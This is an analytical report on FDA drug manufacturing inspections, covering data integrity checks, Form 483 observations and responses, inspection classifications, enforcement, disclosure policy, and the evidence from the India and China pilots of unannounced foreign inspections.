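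FDA's example for contextual integrity is the whole chromatographic sequence, the list of every sample the instrument measured in a run. The sequence should include all the samples that analysts tested, and it should not contain failing values that the company did not report. The analyst described earlier, who hid a result of 93 percent behind a later 99, would pass the check for factual integrity because the second chromatogram is genuine, but she would fail the check for contextual integrity if the first measurement was still in the sequence or had left a gap.

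A failing result in the sequence doesn't prove dishonesty, because instruments break and analysts spill things. FDA lets a company leave out an aberrant result if the company can justify this scientifically, but objects if it has no adequate reason.

FDA says that problems outside the laboratory, such as missing batch records or unexplained losses of ingredients, may also cast doubt on the contextual integrity of an application. Suppose a company reports three batches of 100,000 tablets, with 10 milligrams of active ingredient in each tablet. Each batch needs 1 kilogram of the ingredient, or 3 kilograms in total. If the warehouse received 5 kilograms and has 1 left, another kilogram is missing, which is enough for a fourth batch. Staff may have used it in trial runs or thrown away a damaged drum, but they should have recorded that. If they did not, the investigator has good reason to ask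 whether there was a fourth batch that failed.

Factual integrity is much easier to establish than contextual integrity. An investigator with the right chromatogram can check a figure in minutes, and a careful company will have the chromatogram ready. Checking contextual integrity has no natural end, because there is always another log or inventory to compare. An investigator with limited time has to decide when the surrounding records look sound enough, and a company that has hidden its failures well may benefit from that decision.

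FDA lists many other warning signs, including correction fluid on original records, repeated tests of the same sample without a good reason, backdated stability results, results copied from one batch to another, and batches left out of stability tests to avoid reporting a failure. When investigators find a discrepancy, they should identify who was involved, what they did, and whether the company should have reported any data it left out.

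Investigators who find a pattern of unreliable data should consider extending the visit to drugs the plant already sells. Similar problems in those drugs would suggest the whole plant is unreliable. OII should then consider either a for-cause inspection or asking CDER to invoke the Application Integrity Policy. Under this policy, FDA can stop its scientific review of a company's applications until the company shows that its data can be trusted.

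### Approve or withhold

The team leader reports any concerns to the programme manager within two business days of the end of the visit, together with Form 483 if the team issued one. The programme manager usually has 20 business days to make a recommendation, but may have fewer because the recommendation must come before FDA's deadline for deciding on the application. FDA commits to these deadlines in return for the fees that companies pay.

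The recommendation is to approve unless the team found significant problems that would affect the plant's ability to do its part. FDA lists many reasons to recommend withholding approval. Some concern honesty, such as misrepresented data or unreported test failures. Others concern ability, such as a plant that lacks the capacity to make the drug, or a failed full-scale trial that the company has not properly dealt with. A significant difference between the processes used for the biobatch and the exhibit batches can also be enough, as can delaying or refusing the inspection. Unfinished full-scale validation is not enough by itself.

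CDER's assessor reviews the inspection report and the company's response before making the final recommendation on the plant. If the company answers the findings soon enough, the assessor may change the assessment in the same round of review. Otherwise CDER may leave the matter to the next round, and investigators may have to return to confirm that the plant has corrected the problem.

FDA doesn't usually send a warning letter when a plant that makes nothing for the American market fails a preapproval inspection. The plant has no drugs on sale in the United States that could harm patients, and refusing approval is already a heavy penalty. The power to refuse approval puts FDA in a stronger position than it has in routine inspections. If FDA finds problems at a plant that already supplies hospitals, it may have to worry that stopping production will cause a shortage. Before approval, the company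 loses money until the problem is fixed. FDA may still face pressure to approve a drug if patients have no good alternative.

### How many visits, and how late they come

In fiscal 2025 FDA carried out 156 inspections to support decisions on applications, including applications for biological products and for changes to approved drugs. About two-thirds of the inspections were abroad, with 36 in China, 35 in India, 15 in the European Union, 2 in the United Kingdom and 15 in other countries. The other 53 were in the United States.

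FDA did not compare the 156 inspections with the number of applications it received, so its count does not show what share of applications leads to a visit. Even with both numbers, the share would be hard to work out, because one application may name several plants and one visit may cover several applications.

In fiscal 2024, the median time between a reviewer's request and the start of the inspection was 105.5 days, according to an FDA report based on 74 inspections. The median was 41 days for new drugs, from only 14 inspections, and 118 days for generics, from 60. Drugs in short supply did not get quicker visits, with a median of 123.5 days.

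These delays support the criticism that FDA visits plants too late in the review. If CDER asks for a visit to a generic manufacturer on day 60 and waits the median 118 days, investigators arrive on day 178. FDA generally aims to decide on a standard generic application within ten months, which leaves about four months to report the findings, correct the problems and check the corrections. That may be enough time to rewrite a procedure, but probably not to rebuild a ventilation system or repeat a long stability study.

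A company that runs out of time must go through another round of review. In conference slides, Murphy (2025) reported that manufacturing was the area most likely to have a major deficiency at each round for generic drug applications submitted in fiscal 2018. Companies had generally resolved the major deficiencies in other areas by the second or third round. Some of the manufacturing deficiencies may have come from the written application, so earlier visits might not have prevented them all.

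FDA has responded by trying to start discussions with companies earlier. Its PreCheck programme, announced in 2025, is for companies building new drug plants in the United States. *FDA PreCheck and the Geography of Regulatory Trust* describes how a company can give FDA a file on the plant, including its layout, equipment and quality system, before construction is complete. FDA comments on the design, and the company can refer to the same file in later applications. Michael Kopcha, the head of CDER's Office of Pharmaceutical Quality, told a public meeting that a plant that successfully completed this phase might not need an inspection when a company later applied to make a drug there.

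PreCheck could prevent expensive mistakes, since moving a wall on a drawing is much cheaper than moving one in a finished factory. But it mainly addresses readiness. When FDA reviews a plant's design, the biobatch and test results for a future drug may not exist yet. If FDA then skips the visit because the plant is well designed, it will need another way to check conformance and data integrity. PreCheck also offers little to existing foreign plants, where FDA makes most of its application visits.

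FDA also responded with proposed commitments, which it published on 14 August 2026 as part of its negotiations with industry over user fees for fiscal 2028 to 2032. Mondaq's *Root Causes* (2026) explains that a company could discuss its supply chain and its plants' inspection history with FDA at a meeting three to six months before submitting an application. If inspection findings threatened approval, the company could meet FDA again to discuss how it planned to correct them. If FDA still refused approval, a further meeting could settle what the company had to do next.

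FDA would also give companies at least 60 days' notice of a visit connected with an original application, but this is already its goal for new drugs. The meetings are the more important change, because a company that learns six months before applying that FDA is worried about one of its suppliers has time to fix the problem or find another supplier. A company that first learns this from a Form 483 may not.

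The proposals apply to new drugs and biological products. FDA negotiates fees for generic drugs separately, and generic applications had the longer median wait in fiscal 2024. FDA has guidance on submitting information about plants before priority generic applications, but most generic companies would gain nothing from the new meetings. FDA plans to publish draft guidance on preparing plants for inspection by October 2028, and to have an independent body hold a public workshop on the results by the end of September 2030.

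## Form 483 and what follows from it

If investigators think something they saw during an inspection may break the law, they list it on Form 483 and hand the form to the most senior person at the plant when the inspection ends. They do this for routine, preapproval and for-cause inspections. Most of what FDA does about a plant after an inspection starts from this list.

### What goes on the form

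The form is based on section 704(b) of the Act, which is narrower than FDA's practice. Before leaving a factory, the inspecting officer must give the owner a written report of conditions that "in his judgment" indicate that a product contains filthy or decomposed matter, or that the plant made or kept it in insanitary conditions that could have contaminated it. This duty would not cover forged laboratory notebooks in a clean factory. By policy, FDA also uses the form to report other significant violations, including violations of CGMP.

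The investigators who made the visit write the form. FDA (2026) explains in draft guidance for companies that receive one that an observation belongs on the form when the investigator judges that the condition is significant and that a product may violate FDA's requirements. The form does not represent the agency's final findings. When the investigators hand it over, CDER has not yet weighed the evidence and the company has not answered in writing. A manager may still be able to show, for example, that a record the investigators thought was missing was in another building.

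Investigators can raise lesser points aloud, as discussion items, without writing them on the form. Some observations unrelated to manufacturing cannot go on it. The form is also not a complete list of a plant's faults, because an abbreviated inspection leaves some of the six systems unexamined. If a team leaves without issuing a form, it found nothing it considered significant in the parts it examined.

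### One finding taken apart

An observation is based on a rule and usually consists of a general statement followed by particulars. Investigators don't usually print the rule's number on forms for drug plants, but FDA's published citation data include it.

A finding at the Rensselaer, New York, plant of Curia, a contract manufacturer, has all of these parts. Arnold & Porter describes it from the warning letter FDA later sent. The general statement is that the plant's laboratory control records were incomplete. The particular is that, when deciding whether a batch of ingredients was acceptable, the plant did not account for all the results its equipment generated. The binding rule for active ingredients is section 501(a)(2)(B) of the Act, because the detailed regulations in part 211 cover finished drugs.

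At a tablet factory, the rule would be 21 CFR 211.194(a), which requires laboratory records to include complete data from all the tests needed to show that a drug meets its specifications. For the imaginary 10-milligram tablet, an investigator might write that laboratory records do not include complete data from all tests, then add that an analyst measured a sample at 93 percent of the labelled dose, deleted the file and reported only a later result of 99 percent.

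The company can check and dispute these details. It might produce a log showing that the balance had failed that morning, but it could do little with a bare statement that its records are incomplete. The details should also include how many records the investigator looked at, because one deleted file among ten is a much worse sign than one among 2,000.

### The company's answer

The investigators present the form at a closing meeting, where management can ask what each observation means. FDA encourages plants to raise scientific disagreements during the inspection and to include any that remain in their written response. If the responsible officials of a company that makes finished drugs were not at the meeting, the company must notify them of the form in writing, which makes it harder for them to claim later that they were not told.

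A company does not have to answer a Form 483, but it must correct any CGMP violation either way. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance On Responding To Form 483 Observations* (2026) advises companies to treat an answer as mandatory, since FDA may rely heavily on it when deciding what to do next. If an answer arrives within 15 business days of the form's issue, FDA generally reviews it in detail before deciding on further action, a practice it announced in 2009. FDA does not ordinarily delay a warning letter to read a later answer.

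A company may be able to explain a missing signature within 15 business days, but it can rarely find out in that time why a sterile filling line keeps becoming contaminated. For complex problems, FDA asks for a plan with dates by that deadline and progress reports afterwards. An executive who can commit money to the repairs should sign the response.

FDA wants the company to assess the danger from drugs it has already sold, find the cause of each problem and look for the same fault elsewhere. In one of its examples, investigators cite a machine that staff cleaned improperly, and interviews then reveal that staff clean other machines the same way. The company should extend its investigation to all of those machines and every drug made on them. FDA also warns companies against testing only the first cause they suspect, and suggests they ask why their own quality unit hadn't found the problem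 before the inspection. That last question may be the most useful, because a plant that repairs only what investigators notice will depend on them to find the next fault.

FDA drafted this advice because it was receiving poor answers. *Don't Just Say "We'll Fix It"* (Richardson, Snow and Walsh, 2026) quotes the agency's complaint about companies that omit relevant data, send far too much of it, or fail to address the root cause. According to the National Law Review (2026), CDER told the great majority of companies to which it sent warning letters in the first half of 2026 that their answers had been inadequate. That count excludes letters about the marketing of weight-loss drugs. It doesn't show that most answers are bad, because a company whose answer satisfied FDA would often have received no letter.

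A manufacturer's answer to a Form 483 is another claim it makes about itself. FDA may check at the next inspection whether the company kept its promises, but until then it relies mostly on documents the company chose to attach. For data integrity findings, FDA recommends that the company hire an outside consultant.

### From inspection report to classification

Meanwhile the lead investigator completes the establishment inspection report, a narrative of the visit with attachments and exhibits such as copied records. The report is much better evidence of how thorough the visit was than the Form 483, which contains only objections, because it also describes what the team examined. If the report on a preapproval inspection isn't ready before FDA's deadline for acting on the application, CDER's assessors have to work from whatever information the inspections office can give them.

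FDA gives each inspection one of three classifications. No action indicated (NAI) means the investigators found nothing objectionable, or nothing that justifies further action. Voluntary action indicated (VAI) means they found objectionable conditions but FDA will leave the company to correct them. Official action indicated (OAI) means FDA considers regulatory action justified. Akin's *ConOps 2.0* (2026), which describes the latest agreement between CDER and the inspections office, notes that CDER makes the final regulatory determinations. CDER may choose a milder classification than the investigators proposed.

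A plant can therefore receive a Form 483 and still be classified as VAI. The number of observations is a poor guide to the outcome, because ten lapses in paperwork may matter less than one contaminated filling line.

### Warning letters, import alerts and the courts

After an OAI classification, FDA may send a warning letter, in which it describes the violations, explains what was wrong with the company's answer and asks for a better one. The letter imposes no penalty, and FDA doesn't have to send one before it takes stronger action. It can also send one without visiting the plant. In June 2026 CDER wrote to nine manufacturers of products containing talc, a mineral that can carry asbestos, citing CGMP violations it had found in records they sent at its request. Some companies received warning letters after recalling their drugs, because FDA thought they hadn't dealt with the rest of the problem.

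If the plant is abroad, FDA can put its drugs on import alert and stop them at the port, as it did with products from several plants in the first half of 2026. This is often quicker than acting against an American factory. FDA can't order a domestic drug plant to close, so it has to either persuade the company to stop or go to court.

A bad inspection can also hold up new drugs. When investigators have covered drugs already on sale and OAI seems likely, FDA staff should, as soon as practical, enter an alert in the computer system that CDER uses to manage applications, without waiting for the final classification. So although a Form 483 is only the investigators' opinion, the same evidence may already count against the company's pending applications. FDA does not enter this alert if the inspection covered only an unapproved drug, because it can withhold approval instead. If the plant has also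 never shown FDA that it can do that kind of manufacturing, FDA leaves that kind off the plant's profile until a further inspection or other evidence confirms the corrections.

When the government goes to court in the most serious domestic cases, companies often settle with a consent decree, a court order whose terms both sides have agreed to. A decree typically requires the company to stop making some or all of its drugs until an outside expert certifies the plant and FDA is satisfied. A company that violates the decree can be held in contempt of court.

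Prosecution is rarer. Shipping an adulterated drug across state lines is a crime even if nobody meant to do it, and a felony if the offender intended to defraud or mislead. A responsible executive can be personally guilty. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a supermarket chain that had kept food in a rodent-infested warehouse. FDA had previously written to him about insanitary conditions.

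### The Application Integrity Policy

If a company invented one table in an application, FDA has reason to doubt the others and may have no quick way to tell which are true. Repairing the factory does not solve this problem. FDA adopted the Application Integrity Policy in 1991, after the generic drug scandal, to deal with it. FDA can invoke the policy when a company has made untrue statements of material fact, or has shown a pattern of other wrongful conduct, such as bribery, that raises a significant question about the reliability of its data.

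FDA then stops reviewing the affected applications until the company has cooperated with its investigation, identified the people involved and removed them from work that affects its applications. The company must also write a plan to prevent the problem from recurring and bring in an outside consultant to audit its data. It may have to withdraw some applications and repeat the tests. FDA normally inspects again before it accepts the data as reliable.

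In an ordinary review, an assessor can rely on a company's figures unless there is reason to doubt them. Under the policy, the company has to establish that its figures are true before FDA will consider them. This is harsh because it delays honest work along with the false, but the harshness also makes the policy a better deterrent than rejecting only the bad application.

Suppose a manager can gain $5 million by faking a stability test. If discovery would only delay that drug, at a cost of $10 million, faking pays unless he thinks the chance of discovery is above half. If discovery would also hold up every other application from his plant, bringing the cost to $100 million, faking stops paying once the chance exceeds 5 percent. The larger penalty deters him only if FDA's inspections make him realistically fear discovery and he cares about the company's other drugs as much as his own.

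### What the statistics can and cannot show

FDA publishes inspection results in a database that it updates weekly. The database includes each inspection's final classification and the regulations the investigators cited. Three regulations have ranked near the top of the drug citations for years. 21 CFR 211.22(d) requires a plant to put its quality unit's duties and procedures in writing and follow them, 211.160(b) requires scientifically sound laboratory controls, and 211.192 requires thorough investigation of unexplained discrepancies and failed batches. In its warning letters to drug manufacturers in the first half of 2026, CDER cited much the same problems, including weak quality units, poor laboratory controls and neglected out-of-specification results.

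These rankings do not show which rules plants break most often, because investigators must cover the quality system at every surveillance inspection but may skip packaging. Suppose one plant in five breaks a rule on quality units and one in five breaks a rule on packaging. If FDA makes 1,000 surveillance inspections and 300 of them cover packaging, investigators who catch every violation will cite the quality unit rule 200 times and the packaging rule 60 times.

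The classifications have a similar weakness. FDA classifies a small minority of drug plants as OAI, but the share depends on which plants it visits. Suppose 100 of 1,000 plants deserve OAI. If FDA visited 200 plants at random, it would expect to find 20 that deserve OAI, or 10 percent of those visited. If it instead used its ranking model, and the model worked well, it might find 60, or 30 percent. Now suppose that the next year FDA repeated those 200 visits and added 100 short ones to low-risk plants, 2 of which deserved OAI. The share would fall to about 21 percent even though no plant had improved. The one-day assessments that FDA began in 2026 could have this effect, depending on how FDA counts them.

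Data for the latest fiscal year are the least reliable. FDA includes only final actions in the database, and serious cases can take longer to settle than clean ones, so an early count may look better than the same count a year later.

Investigators also differ in what they write down. One may put a lapse on the form that another would only mention aloud, or combine three gaps in a procedure into one observation where a colleague would list three. FDA's yearly lists of observations also omit forms prepared outside its electronic system. A rise in the number of forms or observations could therefore come from worse plants, stricter investigators, better targeting or a change in how staff fill in the form. To separate these causes, FDA could send two teams independently to a random sample of plants and compare what they cite.

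### What the public can read

FDA (2011) announced that it was putting more information about inspections online, including a summary of the most common observations. *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (2025), from the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), lists the publication of inspection data and common citations among the proposals that FDA has carried out.

The database contains the rule that investigators cited but little about what they saw, and the form can include far more detail. *This Week at FDA*, a column from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported in October 2025 that FDA had given the Indian manufacturer Hetero Labs a form the previous month with six observations about an undisclosed warehouse where it stored active ingredients. A hospital buyer could not learn that the warehouse existed from a list of regulation numbers.

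FDA releases only some Form 483s. It can choose to post one, and it posts a record once three or more people or organisations have separately requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. It withholds records while an inspection is open or while the agency is pursuing action against the company. Before releasing a form, staff black out trade secrets and other confidential information.

The delay before FDA publishes a Form 483 varies widely. RAPS described three forms that FDA published together. One listed five observations from a September 2025 inspection of Dr. Reddy's Laboratories in India, some of them about insufficient procedures to prevent microbial contamination. Another was more than a year old when FDA published it. It came from a July 2024 inspection of Laboratorios Grifols in Barcelona, where investigators objected to the written procedures, the batch records and the evidence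 that cleaning worked.

On 2 October 2026 FDA released a five-part Transparency Roadmap, one part of which covers compliance and inspection records (Tobacco Reporter, *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap*, 2026). FDA plans to publish more redacted forms and more inspection reports without waiting for requests, but it has not set a schedule or promised to release all of them. It posted its next batch of forms on 26 October.

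### Whether FDA should publish more

The strongest evidence for publication comes from the complete response letter, in which FDA tells a company why it cannot approve a drug. FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) cites an internal analysis from 2015, which found that companies announcing a rejection had left out 85 percent of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness. FDA began publishing these letters in July 2025. In BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* (2026), analysts said that companies had since become more forthcoming, though one of them, Ritu Baral of the investment bank TD Cowen, had not seen the change formally measured. These are the impressions of people whose work the letters make easier, but they are consistent with the 2015 analysis.

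Manufacturers are also tempted to describe their inspections favorably. A published Form 483 would let a hospital compare two suppliers of the same generic drug on more than price and the suppliers' own assurances. It would also help foreign regulators, who routinely ask FDA for inspection records when deciding whether to admit a plant's drugs.

Companies object that the records contain trade secrets. This justifies blacking out a mixing temperature or a coating formula, but not mould on a ceiling or deleted test results, which are of no use to a competitor. Drug names are a harder case because a company may have a real commercial interest in hiding which contractor makes its product. But in October 2025 the news organisation ProPublica reported that FDA's practice of removing drug names from inspection reports had kept doctors, pharmacists and patients from learning whether their medicines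 were affected. A patient can't act on a report that an unnamed tablet was contaminated. FDA would do better to name the drug by default and make the company justify an exception.

The other objection is that a Form 483 contains unproven findings. An investigator may have misunderstood a process, and a company could lose customers over a mistake that FDA later corrects. FDA's practice of withholding open cases reduces this risk but delays the most important information. FDA may hold back the inspection report of a plant classified OAI until it has decided what action to take, so the public may learn of serious faults later than minor ones.

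One way around this is to publish the form with the company's answer and a note on whether FDA has reached a verdict. Readers would have both sides, and the company would have a reason to write a convincing answer on time. This would take considerable work, because an answer may contain more confidential detail than the form and FDA would have to redact both. FDA might also face a legal challenge. When it decided to publish rejection letters promptly, one attorney warned that it might be breaking its own disclosure rules, according to RAPS's *FDA to publish CRLs promptly as drugs are rejected* (2025).

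Publication could also change what investigators write. Some might check their facts more carefully if they knew that investors would read the form, while others might raise a doubtful point aloud instead of writing it down, to avoid a public dispute. The inspection report has a section on what investigators discussed with management, so such omissions would be easier to spot if FDA published the reports along with the forms.

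## Announced and unannounced visits

A Form 483 can list only what investigators saw, which depends partly on how much notice the plant had. FDA investigators have usually arrived at American drug plants unannounced, while foreign plants have often had about three months to prepare.

### Notice at home and abroad

FDA routinely warned foreign plants of inspections for many years, though the law does not require it, according to FDA Law Blog's *Testimony About FDA's Foreign Drug Establishment Inspection Program* (2019). In June 2020, GAO told the Senate that FDA almost never announced inspections in the United States and announced foreign ones up to 12 weeks ahead. There were exceptions to both practices. FDA announces some American inspections so that the right staff and records will be there, and from July 2020 it announced all inspections, domestic and foreign, because of the pandemic.

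How much notice foreign plants got depended mostly on where the investigator was based. In fiscal 2018, investigators from FDA's China and India offices gave plants between zero and five days, but they took part in only 27 percent of the inspections in China and 10 percent of those in India. Investigators who flew in from the United States did the rest, along with every inspection in other foreign countries, and generally gave 12 weeks. In fiscal 2023, FDA still announced 90 percent of its foreign inspections, according to Kwiecinski and Yuan (2026) in *GKS Researchers Publish Study on FDA's Foreign Drug Inspection Gap*. Other regulators also give notice. *The management of good manufacturing practice (GMP) inspections*, a review of the research, puts the typical warning at four to six weeks.

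FDA also usually relied on foreign plants to provide translators, who might be plant employees. Investigators told GAO that this made them less sure of the information they collected. An employee has a reason to want the visit to go smoothly, and may not know the technical vocabulary. If an analyst says she "repeated" a test and the translator says she "checked" it, the investigator may never ask what happened to the first result.

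Investigators from the United States also visited plants back to back on three-week trips that might cover three countries, so staying longer at one plant left less time for the next. A manager who knew the itinerary would know roughly how long he had to stall. FDA schedules domestic inspections one at a time, as it does inspections by investigators living in China or India, so these are easier to extend.

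### What a plant can do with twelve weeks

Some of what a plant does to prepare for an announced visit is harmless or even good. It may mend a leaking roof, recalibrate its balances and train staff who missed a course, which may improve the drugs it makes that month. But the investigators see the plant at its best and have to guess what it is like the rest of the time. If FDA came once every four and a half years, roughly its 2023 pace, a plant with 12 weeks' notice of a two-week visit could satisfy the investigators by being in good order for 14 of about 234 weeks, or 6 percent of the time.

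Given notice, a dishonest plant can also fill in cleaning logs that nobody kept, throw away vials from tests it did not report, coach its operators, and arrange to make its easiest product while the investigators are there. Forging records mostly takes labour. If a clerk needs 15 minutes to fill in a missing page and works eight hours a day, five days a week, he could produce 1,920 pages in 12 weeks, 96 in three working days, and four in an hour.

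Other problems are hard to fix even in three months. The plant can't easily change records that other people hold, such as a supplier's shipping documents or a contract laboratory's files. Any page it forges or batch it invents also has to agree with its other records. And a plant that neglected a two-year stability study can't complete it in that time, so it has to admit the gap or invent the results.

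Advance notice therefore does the most damage to evidence that investigators find by looking around, such as dirt, discarded samples and half-finished paperwork. It does less damage to what they learn by comparing records, if they have time to do so.

### The India pilot of 2014 and 2015

FDA's first sustained attempt to inspect foreign plants without long notice was in India. The journalist Katherine Eban (2019) tells the story in an excerpt from her book *Bottle of Lies*. Altaf Lal, who took over FDA's India office in 2013, learned that plants had written memos telling employees to create false records before FDA visits. Hotel staff passed on investigators' itineraries, which executives from different companies shared in a WhatsApp group. Companies also organised shopping trips, golf outings and visits to the Taj Mahal for investigators. Lal proposed giving short notice or none for all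 inspections in India, and FDA agreed in December 2013.

From January 2014, FDA cut the notice to one business day or less, according to a 2022 GAO report. FDA and State Department staff in India took over the visa letters and hotel bookings. Eban reports that Lal's colleague Atul Agrawal, who ran the pilot, arranged travel through the American embassy because staff in FDA's own India office had been leaking plans to the industry.

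Agrawal suspected that news of the first visit, to a Ranbaxy plant, had also leaked, so he moved the visit from Monday to Sunday. The investigators found dozens of workers preparing and backdating records. At another company's plant, investigators found flawless records of sterility tests on samples that did not exist.

Eban writes that the rate of inspections ending in official action indicated (OAI) rose by almost 60 percent under the pilot. This figure is hard to interpret because she gives neither the starting rate nor the number of inspections. FDA does not seem to have published its own figure, and there appears to be no academic study of the pilot.

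GAO counted 110 FDA drug inspections in India in fiscal 2013 and 204 in fiscal 2015, nearly all of which fell within the pilot. It also found that 8 percent of all foreign drug inspections from fiscal 2012 to 2018 ended in OAI. If India had started at that rate, a 60 percent rise would have taken it to about 13 percent, which would mean about 9 serious cases in 2013 and about 26 in 2015. With numbers this small, chance alone would produce a difference in rates at least that large, in either direction, about one time in five.

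Besides changing the notice it gave, FDA nearly doubled the number of inspections in India, so it probably reached plants that it knew less well. Investigators may also have been looking harder for false records, since Ranbaxy had pleaded guilty in 2013 to felonies over falsified data. Rx-360's *GMP Drug Warning Letters Issued in Calendar Year 2015* (2018) counted 19 warning letters about foreign drug plants in 2015. Fifteen cited data integrity problems, and ten of those went to India, probably because FDA was paying more attention to India and China.

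What investigators saw directly is still good evidence despite these doubts. An investigator who catches workers forging records can tell without a control group that a few days' warning would have let the factory hide something. It is uncertain how often a surprise visit makes that much difference.

FDA ended the pilot in the summer of 2015. According to GAO, FDA said that it lacked a sufficient protocol and evaluation criteria for an initiative limited to one country, and that it needed to analyse the data to see how the pilot had affected its own resources, Indian companies and its other foreign inspections. Eban suggests that FDA was instead responding to political pressure to approve more cheap generics while the public was angry about drug prices, but she gives no direct evidence that this pressure ended the pilot. FDA's explanation is also weak, because it could have written evaluation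 criteria and continued the pilot.

About a year later, FDA officials told Indian regulators and drug executives at a meeting in New Delhi that routine inspections would go back to advance notice. FDA kept two practices from the pilot, leaving plants out of travel arrangements and having colleagues brief investigators before they left.

### GAO's criticisms and the second pilot

Congress pushed FDA to try again and told it to spend $3.5 million of its fiscal 2021 funding on pilots of unannounced and short-notice inspections in India and China. GAO's 2022 report mainly criticized FDA for not having settled how the pilot would work. As of July 2021, FDA had not hired a contractor to help it choose measures and decide how to compare the two kinds of visit. It also lacked good historical data, because it had not systematically tracked which foreign inspections were unannounced, as GAO found in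 December 2019. FDA added a field for this to its database in June 2020, just before the pandemic led it to announce every visit.

GAO asked FDA to follow five practices for designing a pilot:

- set clear, measurable objectives
- decide what information to collect and how
- plan how to analyse it
- consider whether the approach would work on a larger scale
- keep the people affected informed

FDA had said it ended the first pilot because the pilot lacked a protocol and evaluation criteria, and it risked running a second one that would be just as hard to interpret.

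FDA accepted GAO's recommendation, and GAO later marked it as carried out. Congress also ordered FDA to report on what the pilot found and how to achieve parity between domestic and foreign inspections, according to Pharmaceutical Processing World's *FDA ordered to ramp up unannounced foreign inspections*.

The new pilot began in India in March 2022. Citeline's *Surprise US FDA Facility Inspections Resume In India* reported that Robert Califf, then FDA's commissioner, promised Congress "hundreds" of unannounced or short-notice inspections. FDA planned to complete about 250 unannounced and 250 announced inspections across India and China, according to GAO in 2024. By May 2024, FDA had started 110 unannounced inspections but only 32 announced ones.

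Plants in the announced group get at least eight weeks' notice. FDA counts a visit as unannounced if the plant gets 72 hours' notice or less, though some plants get less than an hour. A visit at nine on Monday morning therefore counts as unannounced even if the plant learned of it at nine on Friday morning and its staff had the whole weekend to forge records. If many visits in the pilot come with two or three days' warning, the results will understate what investigators could find with little or no notice.

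For safety, FDA decided to send two investigators on each unannounced visit in the pilot, though most inspections had historically had only one. If the announced visits have only one investigator, any difference in findings may come from the second investigator rather than the lack of notice.

FDA evaluated the first phase in India internally in April 2023, and the lessons GAO reported are about logistics. Investigators twice found another country's regulator already at the plant, which caused no difficulty. One plant had gone out of business, and staff at another, whose drugs were on import alert, said the plant was not ready. In both cases, FDA sent the investigators to a different plant the next day. This is good evidence that surprise visits are practical, but it doesn't show whether they find more problems. FDA expected the final evaluation to take several years.

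GAO also criticised FDA's plan to test independent interpreters, because FDA had not chosen criteria for judging the results. FDA has since designed the pilot, which would use State Department interpreters on 34 to 119 inspections in mainland China. But in July 2025 it told GAO that it could not start the pilot without more resources. Independent interpreters matter for surprise visits too, because an investigator learns less if she has to question staff through an employee of the plant.

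### The change after May 2025

On 6 May 2025 FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections of foreign plants that make food, medicines and other medical products for Americans. Its commissioner, Martin Makary, said foreign companies had enjoyed a "double standard". FDA also planned to clarify its policies so that investigators would refuse lodging and transport, including taxis and limousines, from the companies they regulate. FDA had told GAO years earlier that it no longer involved drug plants in travel arrangements, but the new policy also covers other industries.

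The day before, the White House had published an executive order directing FDA to improve its routine reviews of foreign drug plants, using higher fees on those plants where the law allowed. In *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025), the law firm Cooley questioned how quickly FDA could carry out the expansion, given its shortage of investigators and recent staff cuts.

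Two senior FDA officials, Miller and Zeta, published the first results in 2026 in *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise*. The table's approximate visit counts are calculated from their percentages.

| FDA office | Period | Inspections | Unannounced | Approximate number unannounced | Approximate number announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Fiscal 2025 | 139 | 47% | 65 | 74 |
| India | Fiscal 2026 to date | 76 | 87% | 66 | 10 |
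| China | Fiscal 2025 | 192 | 19% | 36 | 156 |
| China | Fiscal 2026 to date | 114 | 61% | 70 | 44 |

Partway through fiscal 2026, FDA had made about as many unannounced visits in India as in all of fiscal 2025. The percentage of visits that were unannounced rose so steeply there mainly because FDA had made very few announced visits. In China, the number of unannounced visits had nearly doubled.

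Some press reports give the wrong period for these figures. News India Times, for example, assigned the 87 percent to a fiscal year that ended on 31 March. FDA's fiscal year runs from October to September, so the 2026 figure covers part of a year that began in October 2025.

Miller and Zeta's percentages are for FDA's India and China offices, so they may not describe every visit to the two countries. Rediff, an Indian news site, counted 212 inspections of Indian drug plants in calendar 2025, compared with 139 in the India office's figures for fiscal 2025. If the 139 were all drug inspections and the other 73 were all announced, about 31 percent of visits in India would have been unannounced, rather than 47 percent. The true share could be between those two figures or higher, since the counts cover different periods and may cover different products.

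The expansion also makes the pilot harder to complete. FDA needed many more announced inspections for its comparison, but it has almost stopped doing them in India. It could use announced inspections from earlier years instead, but the plants, the investigators and FDA's priorities will have changed since then.

### Does surprise find more?

When the FDA announced the change, it said it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though foreign companies had been warned of inspections. Kwiecinski and Yuan make a similar argument in their study of inspections from 2014 to 2024. According to the press release about the study, EIN Presswire's *FDA Foreign Inspection Gap Grows as U.S. Drug Imports Surge*, they analysed 177,170 inspection classifications. Investigators found objectionable conditions (a classification of VAI or OAI) in 61.9 percent of foreign inspections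 and 49.3 percent of domestic ones. The rate was 69.0 percent in China and 62.3 percent in India. The press release concludes that unannounced visits will probably reveal even higher rates abroad. Kwiecinski runs a company that sells regulatory data, though the study had no external funding.

That conclusion is plausible, but the study compares countries rather than kinds of visit. In its data, plants with weeks of warning did worse than plants with none. Notice surely doesn't make factories worse, so other differences between the two groups must matter a great deal. FDA also announced American inspections in advance during part of the pandemic, which blurs the comparison further.

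The 177,170 classifications also seem to be mostly for food, devices and other products, since GAO counted only 12,135 drug inspections, foreign and domestic, in the seven years to fiscal 2018. For drug plants alone, GAO found deficiencies in 64 percent of foreign inspections and 59 percent of domestic ones, a gap of about 5 points, compared with nearly 13 in the study. The mix of products or the different years may explain some of the difference.

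Following one country as the amount of notice changes would be more informative. Rediff reports that 20 of 284 drug inspections in India were classified as OAI in 2024 and 11 of 212 in 2025. The rate fell from 7.0 to 5.2 percent as FDA was moving towards surprise visits, though one might expect it to rise if surprise visits find more problems. The share classified as either VAI or OAI did rise, from 44 to 49 percent. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

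A few late classifications could also erase the fall in OAI. At the 2024 rate, FDA would have classified about 15 of the 212 inspections as OAI, so the decline amounts to four plants. An analyst quoted by Rediff offered another explanation, that FDA had already filtered out the weaker plants. Plants on import alert drop out of routine inspections, so the ones FDA still visits could look better on average even if none had improved.

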